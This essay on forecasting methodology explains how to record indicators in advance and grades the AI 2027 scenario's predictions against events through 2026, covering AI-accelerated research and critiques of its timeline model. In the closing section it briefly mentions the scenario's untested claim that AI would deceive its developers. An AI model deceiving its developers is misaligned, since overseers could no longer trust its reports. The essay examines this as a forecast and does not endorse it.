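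An author can get more results by making the same claim about many countries. Out of thirty, perhaps five will have insurers that send half of their customers' claims to AI agents. Those five may be unusual, for example because they were already short of claims handlers, so the author should record why she expects them to resemble the rest. She can also add claims with a lower threshold, such as one about what happens to recruitment once the share reaches 10 per cent.

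### Recording indicators in advance

An indicator is an observation that an author names in advance and expects to differ depending on which path events are taking. The entry for each indicator should include the source, the date, the threshold and what the author will conclude from a result on either side of the threshold.

It helps to keep separate indicators for the "if" and for its link to the "then". In the insurance scenario, the share of claims that agents settle by mid-2027 is evidence about the "if". Recruitment at the first insurers to adopt agents is evidence about the link, and can weaken the case for it years before adoption is widespread.

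AI companies have begun to publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. The rate varied widely by type of task, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing code for running models. OpenAI wants the law to require all laboratories to report such figures.

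Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic said it might imminently meet the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from an investigation by her colleagues at METR that it already had. Their central estimate was about twice the earlier rate, but they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Choosing a threshold in advance makes it harder to change the standard later, but people may still disagree about whether anyone has reached it.

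Indicators also become less useful over time, as CFG expected RE-Bench to. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A scenario author who relies on one test should therefore name a substitute at the start.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it gives dates for many of its predictions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors wrote it one period at a time, starting with mid-2025, then scrapped the draft and started over. In the story, AI assistants are impressive but unreliable in 2025, coding becomes largely automated in early 2026, and the Chinese government takes charge of the country's AI projects in mid-2026. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown"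 ending.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. The table gives some of the results.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
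| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

For numerical predictions, the group calculated a pace, where 100 per cent means progress matched the scenario and 50 per cent means it was half as fast. It put the overall pace at roughly 65 per cent and judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

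The 65 per cent figure depends on how the group combined its results. It averaged within categories before averaging across them, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it regards as less informative than capability. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. In the scenario, the final acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 21 months become 32 and the acceleration begins in December 2027, but at 84 per cent it begins in May 2027. The group's reason for averaging by category is sensible, but it would be more convincing if the group had fixed the method before seeing the results.

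Over short periods, very different descriptions can fit the same facts. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September and described progress as one month behind. Because the delay was one month in six, progress could also be described as running at 83 per cent of the predicted pace.

The speed-up that AI gives to AI research scored especially badly. After publishing the scenario, its authors lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up had been at the start. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed a score of 17 per cent mostly to this revision. Suppose the scenario has the speed-up growing from 10 to 30 per cent, and it actually grows from 2 to 12 per cent in the same period. It has gained only 2 of the predicted 20 points when measured from the scenario's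 starting point, or 10 per cent of the predicted pace, but 10 points when measured from its true starting point, or 50 per cent.

In the August regrading, the group put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Progress may well have sped up, but the group had also dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. The SWE-bench score had risen only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, so leaving it out probably raised the average. The group considered the section on early 2026 very accurate. It considered the one on mid-2026 less accurate, because China did not appear to have brought its AI projects together. The largest numerical error was in the prediction of how much the public cares about AI.

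In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's investigation that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which would put events five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent. The new figure is one uncertain measure at one company, so it doesn't replace the earlier averages.

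Their forecasts changed a lot. In August, Lifland's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers was January 2030. In November, he and his colleagues all expected AI that could replace a company's entire research staff, a harder milestone, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

### Critics of the timeline model

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a model based on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI system can complete. Critics objected most to its assumption that each doubling of the horizon might take less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. The model then predicts that AI will be able to do tasks of any length after 50 months, whether systems start with tasks of one minute or one day.

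The forecasters have since conceded part of this. They now call time horizons a serviceable method with "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so much about whether the trend will speed up, and they give more weight to coding uplift. The graph they originally shared also contained an error. The horizon had grown at 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace of a typical curve from the underlying model.

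Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measure is misleading because tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicts. His evidence and METR's estimate may both be right if AI can speed up research without completing long tasks on its own.

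Another critic has published predictions that readers can compare with the scenario. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that nothing particularly scary will have happened by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The second prediction would be easier to judge if it included a threshold like Anthropic's.

### What the grading leaves untested

The grading covers the period leading up to automated AI research, but the scenario's most disputed claims are about what happens afterwards. Nobody can yet check whether AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year, or whether it would deceive its developers. The two endings depend on a choice OpenBrain makes, so at most one of them can ever be scored.

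A good score for 2025 and 2026 also does not mean that the later claims are likely to be right. Many of the early predictions extend trends in revenue, computing power and test scores, and a forecaster could have made them without believing anything in the second half of the scenario. To credit the scenario's reasoning, a grader would have to show that its predictions were more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the trends as of April 2025.

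Calculating a pace also assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a different speed. Anyone can calculate a pace for a scenario in which revenue and capability rise, even one that ends with AI levelling off. The prediction about China is more informative about the path because it concerns how a government would respond, and by mid-2026 events had diverged from it.

Kokotajlo's earlier record is some reason to take the scenario seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 post about the next five years as remarkably accurate, although US chip export restrictions and AI's first win over people at the board game Diplomacy both came years sooner than he had predicted. But this is only one scenario, and readers picked it out after it had done well. A fairer test would use scenarios listed before anyone knew the results and graded by people who had written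 none of them.
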